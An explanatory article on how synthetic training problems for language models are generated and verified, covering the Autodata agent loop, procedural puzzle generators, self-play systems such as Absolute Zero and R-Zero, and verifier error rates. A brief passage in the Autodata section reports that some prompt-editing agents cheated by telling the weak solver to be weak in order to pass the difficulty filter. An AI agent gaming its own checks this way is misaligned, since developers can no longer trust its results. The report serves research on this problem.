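The first rewrite has a less obvious weakness. Its answer is also 30, so a model that has memorized the seed's answer can get it right without reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues gave 20 models reversed problems from MATH, 2.9% of the responses repeated the original answer. In one case, the model correctly calculated −1, then reasoned its way back to the original answer of 20.

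### Questions from documents and concepts

Documents supply facts and topics that a short prompt would not bring up. In the simplest method, a model extracts exercises the documents already contain. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *More Data or Better Data?*, divided textbooks into sections, had a model extract question-answer pairs, and removed weak items and near-duplicates. They built an algebra dataset and a calculus dataset this way. The two had markedly different effects on the model trained on them, so a sound extraction procedure does not guarantee useful questions.

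A model can also write questions that do not appear in the document. Such a question may depend on a passage the student will not see, or on facts that the student's search tool cannot find. Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) addressed the second problem in *S3-R1*, where they trained a model to answer questions by searching. They took the 10,000 training questions on which the model had done worst or been least consistent, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the documents behind each one, and asked it to write a different question. Gemini then answered the new question twice, first from the correct documents and then from the top 40 results of a keyword search. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers largely agreed. On one benchmark the model had not trained on, the synthetic data raised the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in eight attempts from 52.1% to 60.5%. On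 the benchmark that supplied the original training questions, the share rose only from 44.8% to 46.0%.

A developer can use a model to write problems that combine concepts never found together in one document. The model lists the concepts in many documents and connects them in a graph. A program then picks a chain of linked concepts, and the model writes a problem that uses them all. Zhao, Guo and colleagues attribute this method to an earlier system, SynthLLM. Another system, MathFusion, combines whole problems, for instance by arranging them in sequence. The risk is that the new problem merely places two exercises side by side.

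Developers can also aim new problems at a model's weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues searched existing datasets for problems similar to those their model had failed. Training on the 75,000 they found lowered its MATH score by 1.7 points. When a model instead wrote new problems resembling these, and the researchers kept only those it answered the same way twice, the score rose by 3.7 points. However, a model writing problems on topics that models find hard is likely to make mistakes itself. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) therefore removes invalid, incomplete and ambiguous problems, and derives the answers by comparing those of three stronger models and checking by hand.

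### How often the problems are flawed

In *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025), Shen, Liang and colleagues had five models of different sizes write 10,000 questions based on the NuminaMath collection. They initially estimated that fewer than 30% were flawed. They then chose a sample with a high share of suspect questions, and mathematics experts labeled the first flaw in each.

| Flaw | Questions |
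|---|---|
| Conditions contradict each other | 300 |
| One condition is impossible by itself, such as a negative area | 171 |
| Leftover instructions such as "please rewrite", or the answer itself | 143 |
| Errors in language or notation | 119 |
| Missing information | 115 |

Running a solution program does not reliably catch these flaws. *RePro* (2026) gives the example of a problem in which a week has eight days of 24 hours. A program will compute 192 hours without raising an error.

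*X-Coder* (2026) used a strong model, GPT-5, to look for flaws in synthetic programming tasks. GPT-5 passed every test on 67% of the tasks. On another 3%, it passed fewer than a fifth of the tests. Those tasks may be ambiguous or unsolvable, but they may also just be hard or have faulty tests. This uncertainty becomes a serious problem when a developer rewards a model for writing difficult problems. Lai and colleagues point out that an impossible problem gets the highest difficulty score, because no attempt solves it.

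### Autodata: an agent that tests its own questions

*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, used a loop instead of a single prompt to generate questions. An agent has a question written, tests it on other models and asks for a new one if the question fails the test. In the first experiment, the questions were based on computer science papers and had no single correct answer, so each came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer.

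| Role | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Kimi-K2.6 | Runs the loop and passes on feedback |
| Challenger | Kimi-K2.6 | Reads the paper; writes background, question, reference answer and rubric |
| Quality verifier | Kimi-K2.6 | Looks for leaked answers, recall questions and bad rubrics |
| Weak solver | Qwen3.5-4B | Attempts the question three times |
| Strong solver | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Attempts the question three times |
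| Judge | Kimi-K2.6 | Scores the attempts against the rubric |

To detect leaks, the verifier tries to answer the question by paraphrasing the background and the question itself. If it can, it rejects the question. It also rejects questions that ask only for recall, such as "which" or "how many" questions. It flags requests to explain why a method works, because weak models already do well on those.

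The two solvers then try each question. It passes only if the strong solver averages at least 65%, the weak solver stays below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 percentage points. (The prompts in the paper's appendix set looser limits for the two solvers.) The assumption is that a question requires real reasoning if a much larger model answers it well and a small one does not. If a question fails, the challenger receives the reason and must try a different angle.

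Early attempts usually asked for a broad summary of the paper, which the weak solver could write. Later ones asked about particular steps of an algorithm or details of an experiment. An accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average, and in 80% of the failed rounds the question was too easy. The loop produced 2,800 accepted questions from more than 10,000 papers, and 1,300 of those questions passed a final quality check.

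For comparison, Kulikov and colleagues had the challenger's model write questions with a single prompt. The weak and strong solvers scored almost the same on those questions (67.7% and 69.6%), but much further apart on the loop's questions (45.8% and 77.2%). The researchers then trained the weak solver by reinforcement learning on 1,300 questions of each kind.

| Test | Before training | Trained on single-prompt questions | Trained on Autodata questions |
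|---|---|---|---|
| New single-prompt questions | 63.0 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| New Autodata questions | 36.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 |
| PRBench-Legal (separate experiment) | 28.0 | 37.7 | 44.1 |

Training on Autodata's questions gave better results even on the test made of single-prompt questions. In the first two rows, Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions, supplied the training reward and graded the tests, which weakens the evidence. The third row is stronger evidence because it comes from an existing legal benchmark and GPT-5 did the grading. The trained 4-billion-parameter model even beat the untrained strong solver, which scored 40.4.

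In law, the single-prompt questions were too hard. The weak solver averaged 15.9% and often scored zero on nearly every attempt, which gives reinforcement learning few differences in score to learn from. The loop made the questions easier, raising the average to 28.3%. The share of questions whose difficulty suited training at least moderately well rose from 46% to 95%. In both subjects, the loop helped by matching the difficulty to the student.

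The gain was much smaller on a benchmark of scientific and mathematical problems, where Autodata added 1.0 points and the simpler method 0.7. Part of the improvement came from shorter reasoning. For 55% of the answers that changed from wrong to right on held-out questions from the loop, the untrained model had reached its length limit before finishing. These comparisons also use equal numbers of questions, although each Autodata question takes several times as much computation.

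The researchers also had an agent improve the loop's prompts. It read records of failed attempts, edited the instructions, and kept changes that improved results on other papers. The share of questions that separated the two solvers rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. One new rule required the challenger to treat a question as too easy if a solver could answer it without reading the paper. Another removed negative points from the rubrics because they had often lowered the strong solver's score by mistake.

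Some agents cheated by changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak. Others wrote questions that depended too much on one paper's experimental numbers, and the rule that questions must require reading the paper could make that more common. Such questions distinguish the weak solver from the stronger one, but a model trained on them learns little that applies elsewhere.

### Using code to build and check problems

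Code can supply the certainty that a judge model lacks. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, turn competitive programming tasks, each with a program known to solve it, into word problems:

1. A model reduces the task to its mathematical core.
2. It blends that core with a passage from an educational text to make a story.
3. It studies the branches in the program and chooses inputs that exercise different ones, then puts those numbers into the story.
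4. The program runs on each input and records intermediate values, which the model uses to write a reasoning trace.

The program computes the answers, so arithmetic errors are unlikely. But if a story misstated one of the program's rules, its answer would still be wrong.

After reinforcement learning with this data, Qwen3-4B's average on general reasoning rose from 58.9 to 62.7, a gain of 3.8 points, or 2.5 without the project's own test. The story form appears to matter, since the model scored 77.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks after fine-tuning on the stories and 43.9 after fine-tuning on programming problems in their original form. The researchers suspect that the familiar contest format prompts a model to recall code it has memorized.

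*Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead lets an agent explore with code, for example by listing many cases, noticing a pattern and building a harder problem around it. A second agent checks the proposed solution for errors, and a third judges whether the key idea has become harder to find. Adding tedious calculation does not count. The researchers ran the system on 100 seeds with five models, allowing up to 20 attempts per seed. An outside judge, GPT-5.2, confirmed between 74 of 90 and 98 of 98 accepted problems, depending on the model. As a solver, GPT-5.2 at its high setting got 70% of the seeds and between 61% and 70% of the new problems right, so some of the models hardly made the problems harder for a solver that strong.

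### Why variety shrinks

A language model mostly generates likely text, so the same prompt tends to produce the same few kinds of problem. Fine-tuning can strengthen this tendency. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 models and examined three model families at several stages of training. In those families, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest shift, toward answers the base model was already more likely to give.

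Researchers usually measure variety by comparing all pairs of problems in a set. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences two problems share. Embedding similarity compares meaning. A model converts each problem *i* into a list of numbers *e*ᵢ, and for *n* problems the score is

average similarity = [2 / *n*(*n* − 1)] × sum over all pairs *i* < *j* of cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. On both measures, a lower score means more variety.

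In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared 1,477 problems from a human-written school curriculum with model-written problems on the same topics. They asked for one problem at a time, and separately for 20 at once with an estimate of each problem's probability.

| Writer | Self-BLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.394 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.2, one at a time | 0.852 | 0.651 |
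| GPT-5.2, 20 at once | 0.516 | 0.391 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one at a time | 0.803 | 0.536 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 20 at once | 0.462 | 0.342 |

The problems Gemini wrote 20 at a time were as varied as the human ones by embedding similarity. But both measures can miss what a problem asks the student to do, so Tan and colleagues sorted the problems by task. About 49% of the human problems asked for a computation, compared with 81% of those that models wrote one at a time. Prompting for variety reduced the models' share to 64%, but they still wrote almost no problems about analyzing someone's reasoning or connecting two representations. Much of the new variety was in names and numbers. Training small models on human problems did not make the tasks varied either, as 96% of their output still asked students to compute something or construct something such as a graph.

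Changing what goes into the prompt looks more promising than asking for variety. The number of seed problems matters, for example. To control how varied a set is, *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) starts with *k* seeds and generates (*n* − *k*)/*k* new problems from each, for a total of *n*. With 1,000 problems and 10 seeds, each seed has 99 similar problems generated from it. Drawing each question from a different document, as Autodata does, avoids this repetition.

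The form of the seed problem also affects how much the generated problems vary. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) generated ten variants of each of 100 problems. The average distance between variants (1 minus cosine similarity) was 0.07 when the model rewrote the text directly, and 0.37 when the system first converted the problem into mathematical code, which removes the original wording.

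Using several models to write problems should also help, since *The One-Word Census* found that most of the variety in answers was between models. The benefit is limited, because models that avoided the most common answer tended to choose the second most common. Developers also have to check variety across the whole dataset. Autodata judges questions one at a time, so it could accept a thousand good questions that all test the same skill. Kulikov and colleagues list dataset-wide checks as future work.

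## Problems made by programs and by models that set their own tasks

A procedural generator is an ordinary program that inserts random parameters into a fixed text and includes a check for the answer. It can produce another thousand problems with almost no extra work, and nobody has to solve them first. The generator also has a setting for difficulty, which a collection of exam questions lacks.

### How a generator works

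The sketch below is an illustration. It makes puzzles in which the solver has to pick numbers that add up to a target.

```
make_puzzle(d):                        # d = difficulty
    n       = d + 4
    numbers = n different random whole numbers from 1 to 50
    chosen  = a random selection of two or more of them
    target  = sum of chosen
    text    = "Pick numbers from {numbers} that add up to {target}."
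    return text, numbers, target

check(answer, numbers, target):
    if answer uses only entries of numbers, each at most once,
       and they add up to target:  return 1
    otherwise:                     return 0
```

At difficulty 1, the program might draw 14, 3, 27, 8 and 19 and choose 3, 8 and 19, which makes their sum, 30, the target. A model that answers 3 and 27 is also right, and the check accepts this answer because it tests the rules of the puzzle instead of comparing the answer with a stored one. Each step up in difficulty adds a number, which doubles the possible selections. The program can produce a bad puzzle. For example, if it chose 8 and 19, the target would be 27, which is already in the list.

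*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes two advantages that such a program has over the model in training. The program can run code, while the model has to work in words, so an ordinary sorting routine can grade a model that sorts a list by reasoning. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one. To make a Sudoku, a program fills in a complete grid and blanks some of the cells, and to check an answer it only has to look at the rows, columns and boxes. It can make an integration problem without integrating anything, by differentiating a function and giving the model the derivative to integrate.

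RLVE adjusts the difficulty during training to avoid problems that the model always or never solves. Each generator starts at level 0. When the model gets at least 90% of the problems at the top level right, the top level rises by one. Once the range of levels has reached a set width, each rise also removes the easiest level.

### Reasoning Gym and SynLogic

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 problem generators with verifiers, covering algebra, geometry, graphs, logic, games and other subjects. Some parameters, such as the number of nodes in a graph, control difficulty, and others change only the wording or notation.

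In one experiment, two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were trained to spell words backward. One began with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones whenever it scored above 70% over 20 training steps, while the other got words of every length from the start. The first learned faster and finished with better scores, even on the longest words. Skills also carried over between subjects. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the same model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%, although the training included no problems from either subject. Some of the gain may come from learning to present answers properly, since the training reward included a bonus for format.

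For *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), some of them at the Chinese company MiniMax, assembled 35 logic tasks, including Sudoku, ciphers and the Game of 24. They had to develop 33 of these themselves because the makers of nearly all existing logic benchmarks had kept their generating code private. The upper limit on difficulty was the hardest setting at which R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini solved a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. The lower limit was the easiest setting at which ordinary chat models had a pass rate between 0 and 0.5. Within these limits, they generated 33,000 puzzles for a 32-billion-parameter model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they lowered the difficulty, dropped eight tasks that it still never solved, and generated 16,000 puzzles.

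After reinforcement learning on these puzzles, the larger model scored 25.5% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 19.2% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The smaller model scored 8.0% on BBEH, below the 12.4% of Qwen's ordinary instruction-tuned version, but it beat that version on KOR-Bench, another logic benchmark. *PuzzleClone* (2025), from another team with its own code, used SynLogic's puzzles as seeds for 35,829 new ones, and training on those worked at least as well.

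### Generators written by models

Writing generators by hand limits how many kinds of task there can be. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, handed the job to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

1. The researchers collected about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "date calculation".
2. For each keyword, the model wrote eight environments in Python, each with a generator, a question template and a verifier.
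3. The same model reviewed the code and sample questions for unclear wording and loopholes. The verifier had to work without a reference answer, or the task had to be much easier with code than by hand. An environment that failed got one revision.
4. The model attempted the problems, and a statistical test removed every environment whose problems did not get harder as the difficulty setting rose.

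He and colleagues kept 418 of roughly 800 environments and drew 16,000 training problems from them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these problems for 400 steps with DAPO, a variant of DeepSeek's algorithm. The model received a reward only if its response had the right format and the verifier accepted the answer.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 65.9 | 75.2 |
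| BBEH | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 14.0 |

The BBEH result is weaker than it looks, because always giving each task's most common answer would score 13.1. BBH is not a fully independent test, since the researchers took some of their keywords from its problems. The two mathematics gains are more convincing, because the environments contained no competition mathematics as such.

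He and colleagues expected verifiers to help because a model can write a check for a problem that it could not solve. To test this, they trained one student on answers that Claude had reasoned out in words, and another on answers that Claude had computed with code. The first scored 68.8 on BBH and the second 74.9, almost the same as the 75.2 with verifiers, so most of the benefit came from running code and very little from checking instead of solving. The number of environments also mattered. With the total held at about 16,000 problems, training on 400 environments gave 75.2, 100 gave 69.9 and 25 gave 71.2. The low score for 100 suggests that which environments are sampled also matters.

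A model-written verifier can contain bugs, or it can enforce a rule that isn't in the question. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SSLogic, a system that checks for both problems. It starts from 400 task families, and agents create new families by rewriting the generators and verifiers. Several independently written solving programs vote on each answer, which catches most bugs. Reviewing agents then read only the question and write their own code to solve it. If too few of them reach the agreed answer, the wording and the code probably describe different puzzles, so the task goes back for repair. Two rounds produced 953 families. In a comparison of 236 new problems with 236 originals, the new ones gave better results by about one point on average in both logic and mathematics.

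### Whether skill at puzzles transfers

Few people need a model that solves number puzzles, so the value of generated tasks depends on which other skills they improve. The table shows scores on mathematics tests before and after reinforcement learning on generated tasks.

| Training tasks | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, mathematics only | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH | 48.5 | 58.2 |
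| Reasoning Gym, mathematics only | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 45.1 | 46.2 |
| SynLogic | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | AIME 2024 | 4.5 | 19.6 |
| SSLogic | Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| SSLogic | Qwen3-8B, reasoning version | AIME 2024 | 71.7 | 74.1 |

Puzzles help most when the model has had little other training. Across five mathematics benchmarks, training on the SSLogic tasks raised the base model's score by an average of 11.3 points and the reasoning model's by 1.6. A base model has not yet learned to work through a question at length and state an answer, and it can learn this from almost any checkable task. Training on SynLogic raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base from 64.6% to 71.8% on MATH500, but the standard instruction-tuned version already scored 76.4%. Puzzles are also no substitute for mathematics data. On AIME 2024, the model trained on SynLogic scored 19.6%, far below DeepSeek's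 distilled model of the same size.

SSLogic tasks work better as a supplement. Adding them to a mathematics training set raised the average over the five benchmarks by 5.4 points after 240 steps. When the mixture also contained ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule behind a pattern of colored squares, the average was 3.7 points below that of mathematics training alone.

The best evidence that puzzles can improve a model already trained for reasoning comes from RLVE. Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand and started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Training in the new environments added an average of 3.37 points across six mathematics, code and logic benchmarks. Continuing the original training added 0.49 points and used over three times as much computation. In a second comparison,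 starting from a small OpenThoughts model, training in the environments led to scores around 2 points higher than training on DeepMath-103K, a mathematics dataset that cost about $138,000 to build.

### Two ways to reward a task setter

A generator produces only the kinds of task that its author thought of. In self-play, one model (the proposer) sets tasks, another (the solver) attempts them, and reinforcement learning can improve both. The approach draws on programs such as AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

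*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both proposer and solver of tasks about short Python programs. In the basic case, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks the answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.

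*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of a base model. One writes mathematics problems in words, and the other solves them. No program can check the solutions, so the solver answers each question ten times and its most common answer becomes the reference.

If *p* is the solver's pass rate, the proposer's reward is

- in Absolute Zero, 1 − *p*, or 0 if the solver never succeeds;
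- in R-Zero, 1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|, less a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.

| Pass rate *p* | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Absolute Zero's formula favors the hardest tasks that the solver can still sometimes do. R-Zero's formula favors tasks on which the solver succeeds half the time, where the scores of its attempts vary most. It rates very hard tasks no higher than very easy ones.

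In practice the two are closer together, because the system has to estimate *p* from a few attempts. In *n* attempts, a solver fails every time with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the proposer then gets nothing. The expected reward in Absolute Zero is therefore

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward is 0.47 at a pass rate of *p* = 0.1, 0.50 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.10 at *p* = 0.9. It peaks at 0.65 when *p* is about 0.26, so even this formula steers the proposer away from nearly impossible tasks.

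Absolute Zero and R-Zero differ more in what *p* means than in their formulas. In Absolute Zero, *p* is the share of attempts that pass a check in Python. In R-Zero, it is the share of answers that match the most common one, whether or not that answer is right, so a question with no correct answer can earn the full reward if the solver's guesses split evenly between two answers.

### What self-play achieved

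Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics. The average of the two, 50.4, was 1.8 points above the best comparable model's trained on human-curated problems, though a model trained on 57,000 curated problems scored higher in mathematics, at 41.6. Absolute Zero's 15.2-point gain in mathematics transferred from code. Two other models that started from the same Qwen model and trained on curated coding problems gained only 3.6 and 4.6 points in mathematics.

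The proposer's reward contributed little to this success. In experiments with the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full system averaged 46.8. The average was 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer with just its prompt. Removing earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt, which had let the system generate a different task each time, lowered the average more, to 43.8.

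R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks in three rounds. With an untrained proposer the model reached only 45.0, so training the proposer contributed more here than in Absolute Zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a human-labeled dataset gave about 50.6, only slightly more than training on R-Zero's own questions. Combining the two methods worked best when R-Zero came first, and for this model that order scored 2.35 points higher than training on the human-labeled data alone.

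### Why the gains stop

R-Zero's gains did not last. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three, and then its scores fell sharply. The majority vote that supplied the reference answers became less reliable as the questions got harder. GPT-4o judged 79% of these answers correct in the first round and 63% in the third. Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline, though. When another model checked the answers, the smallest model had begun to decline with 71% of its reference answers correct, while the largest kept improving until the share fell to 49%.

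In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that many of the questions themselves had become invalid. They had GPT-5.6-Sol examine 200 questions from each round, and the share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero trains the solver only on questions with moderate agreement among the answers. This filter lowered the valid share further, to 27.6% in the fifth round, because ambiguous and contradictory questions tend to produce split votes. To measure the harm, they trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The first solver scored 46.5 and the second 49.9.

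The proposer had also begun to repeat itself. Three types of question made up 59.5% of a fifth-round sample. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed this because it compares wording, and it counted the largest type as 22 different groups. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that the penalty also looks only within the current batch, so the proposer can return to the same questions in a later round. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that this stagnation starts early, at about the time the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of variety do not detect it.

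Li and colleagues built R-Quest to address both problems. They first train the solver to reply "invalid" to flawed questions, and the proposer loses reward when more than half of the solver's replies to a question are "invalid". A frozen copy of the base model also compares each new question with *K* = 8 others from the batch and rejects it if any is of the same type. If a share *q* of the batch is of one type, a question of that type passes with a probability of about (1 − *q*)⁸, which is 43% when *q* is 10% and 6% when *q* is 30%. The proposer therefore quickly loses most of its reward for a type as that type becomes more common.

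After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.8 points above the base model in mathematics, while R-Zero scored 11.6 points below it. R-Quest avoided R-Zero's collapse, but it barely improved after the first five rounds. Its best average rose from 51.6 in those rounds to 51.9 in the next five.

Other successors in 2026 changed the reward or brought back an outside check. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) gives the proposer extra reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree, but disagreement doesn't show which answer is right. In *PhysEvolve* (2026), a model designs simulated physical scenes, and a physics simulator determines the correct answers by computing what happens in them. In *CoEvo* (2026), one model sets and solves problems of cause and effect, and a fixed program judges every step. These outside checks prevent the false reference answers that were a problem in R-Zero, but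 they limit self-play to subjects that someone can simulate or compute.

### What "zero data" leaves out

Both original papers have "zero data" in their titles, which is true in the narrow sense that the researchers supplied no collection of training problems. Absolute Zero started from a single example program, which returns its input unchanged, and even that was optional. But the system also needed a Python interpreter, separate prompts for each role and type of task, and rules for valid programs. For R-Zero, the researchers chose the subject and target difficulty in advance. They wrote a prompt instructing the proposer to act as an expert setter of competition problems, draw on listed branches of mathematics, and write a problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

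The largest input is the base model, which was trained on a great deal of human mathematics and code, and the gains from self-play depend heavily on it. Absolute Zero improved coding versions of Qwen2.5 by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. It improved Llama-3.1-8B by only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 that the same model gained from curated problems. R-Zero added 7.4 and 5.1 points to two Qwen models and less than 3 to two models derived from Llama. The developers of the Llama-derived models had trained them further because reinforcement learning on Llama directly had worked poorly.

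Some systems also rely on outside labels. R-Quest's solver learns to recognize invalid questions from examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labeled. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge so that self-play can cover tasks without checkable answers. Its title also includes "zero data", but it uses a predefined set of preference pairs, in which one response is ranked above another. Li and colleagues use human-made benchmarks to choose which training round to report for each method, picking the one with the highest average. Someone using R-Zero would need similar labeled problems to know when to stop training before the scores fall.

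## Checking answers and choosing problems of the right difficulty

Self-play in R-Zero broke down partly because the majority vote that graded the answers became unreliable on harder questions. Other verifiers also make mistakes, either accepting wrong answers (false positives) or rejecting right ones (false negatives). Which mistake is more common depends mostly on how the verifier works.

### Matching the final answer

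In mathematics, the usual verifier is a short program that ignores the reasoning and compares the final answer with a stored one. Better versions of this program strip out the formatting first and treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.

Such programs rarely accept a wrong answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular ones on answers from a distilled R1 model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on a harder dataset. A program may, for example, fail to treat 3 hours and 180 minutes as equal. The problem grew with stronger models, because they solve harder questions whose answers are more difficult to compare.

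Many of these failures have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that kept their meaning, such as adding a period at the end, and ran them through four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. In the default version of one widely used checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Models don't write all these variants equally often, so the figures are not error rates for real training. Xin also found that one checker systematically accepted certain wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of 1 in 10,000, presumably to tolerate rounding, so it accepted any answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 instead of 10,000.

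### Running tests

A verifier checks code by running it on chosen inputs and examining the outputs. Because only the outputs matter, tests can grade solutions that nobody anticipated. But tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass them all. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, lowered models' pass rates by as much as 28.9%. Extra tests written by a model can also reject correct programs. In an audit of tests that a model had written to close such gaps, 61.9% rejected the known correct solution.

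A well-tuned checking program can be very accurate in a narrow field. The verifier in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) compares the results of scientific computations. In an audit of 1,200 outputs, it accepted three invalid ones and rejected six valid ones. All six described the right surface but used a different mesh from the reference.

### Votes and judges

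Without a reference answer, a pipeline can use the majority vote among the model's own answers, as R-Zero did. This fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

Majority voting often gives more accurate rewards than these figures suggest. At the start of one training run in the review, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong attempt still correctly gets zero if it differs from a wrong majority answer, as when the right answer is 12, the majority answer is 15 and the attempt's answer is 20. This advantage can fade as training pushes the model toward its own most common answers. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps.

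A second language model can also judge answers. If it has a reference answer, it only has to decide whether the two match. Otherwise it has to decide for itself whether the response is right, or score it against a rubric. A judge can grade almost anything, including explanations and essays, but it tends to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH500, a judge model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. When a weak judge used rubrics to grade answers to scientific questions, it wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of cases and wrongly withheld it in 4.4%, measured against the judgments of a panel of stronger models.

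A rubric can itself be wrong. If it leaves out a flaw, even a judge that applies it perfectly will reward answers with that flaw. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

Combining a program with a judge can reduce both kinds of error. Huang and colleagues had a rule-based program check answers first, then sent only the ones it rejected to a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check again. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with this combination averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with the program alone. Training took 25.7% longer than with the program alone.

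### Formal proofs and individual steps

In a formal language such as Lean, a small program checks every step of a proof, so an invalid proof should never pass. The weak point is the translation from ordinary language, because Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. If the translation includes two contradictory assumptions, any conclusion can be proved from them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were vacuously true and others that could not be proved. They also describe a system that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them, but only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

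Formal tools can also check the intermediate steps, which answer matching ignores. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* that such tools disproved 39.3% of the steps in traces that ended in the right answer, and 52.4% in traces that ended in a wrong one. Some of these steps may have been sound but badly translated into formal language.

Cao and colleagues created their own training data by having a model write each step as code and predict the output. They ran the code and kept the step if the output matched the prediction. If the two differed only in a detail such as capitalization, the model rewrote the step to fit the real output. They discarded all other steps.

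It is less clear that checked steps make better training data. *ORACLE* (Yang, Wan and Wang, 2026) used a logic program to check steps while generating examples for fine-tuning. Leaving out the program changed scores by less than two points in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Why hard problems need better verifiers

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct traces and 10% of wrong ones. A teacher model generates 2,000 traces for easy problems, where 60% of its traces are correct, and 2,000 for hard problems, where 5% are correct.

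| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct traces written | 1,200 | 100 |
| Correct traces accepted | 1,140 | 95 |
| Wrong traces written | 800 | 1,900 |
| Wrong traces accepted | 80 | 190 |
| Share of accepted traces that are correct | 93% | 33% |

In general, if a share *p* of the attempts is right and the verifier accepts a share *t* of the right attempts and *f* of the wrong ones, then

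share of accepted traces that are correct = *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

When *p* is small, the share of accepted traces that are correct depends mainly on *f*. For that share to reach 93% in the hard set, the verifier could accept only about 0.4% of the wrong traces instead of 10%.

But real verifiers often do worse on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% to the hardest quarter. At that rate, the verifier in the example would accept only 51 of the 100 correct traces in the hard set, and 21% of the traces it accepted would be correct.

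A developer could require each trace to pass the check twice. If errors in the two checks were independent, about 90 correct and 19 wrong traces would remain, so 83% of them would be correct. Two checks by the same model are not independent, so the real improvement would be smaller. Dropping every problem with few accepted traces would also make the dataset cleaner, but it would remove the hardest problems.

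### Why errors matter more in reinforcement learning

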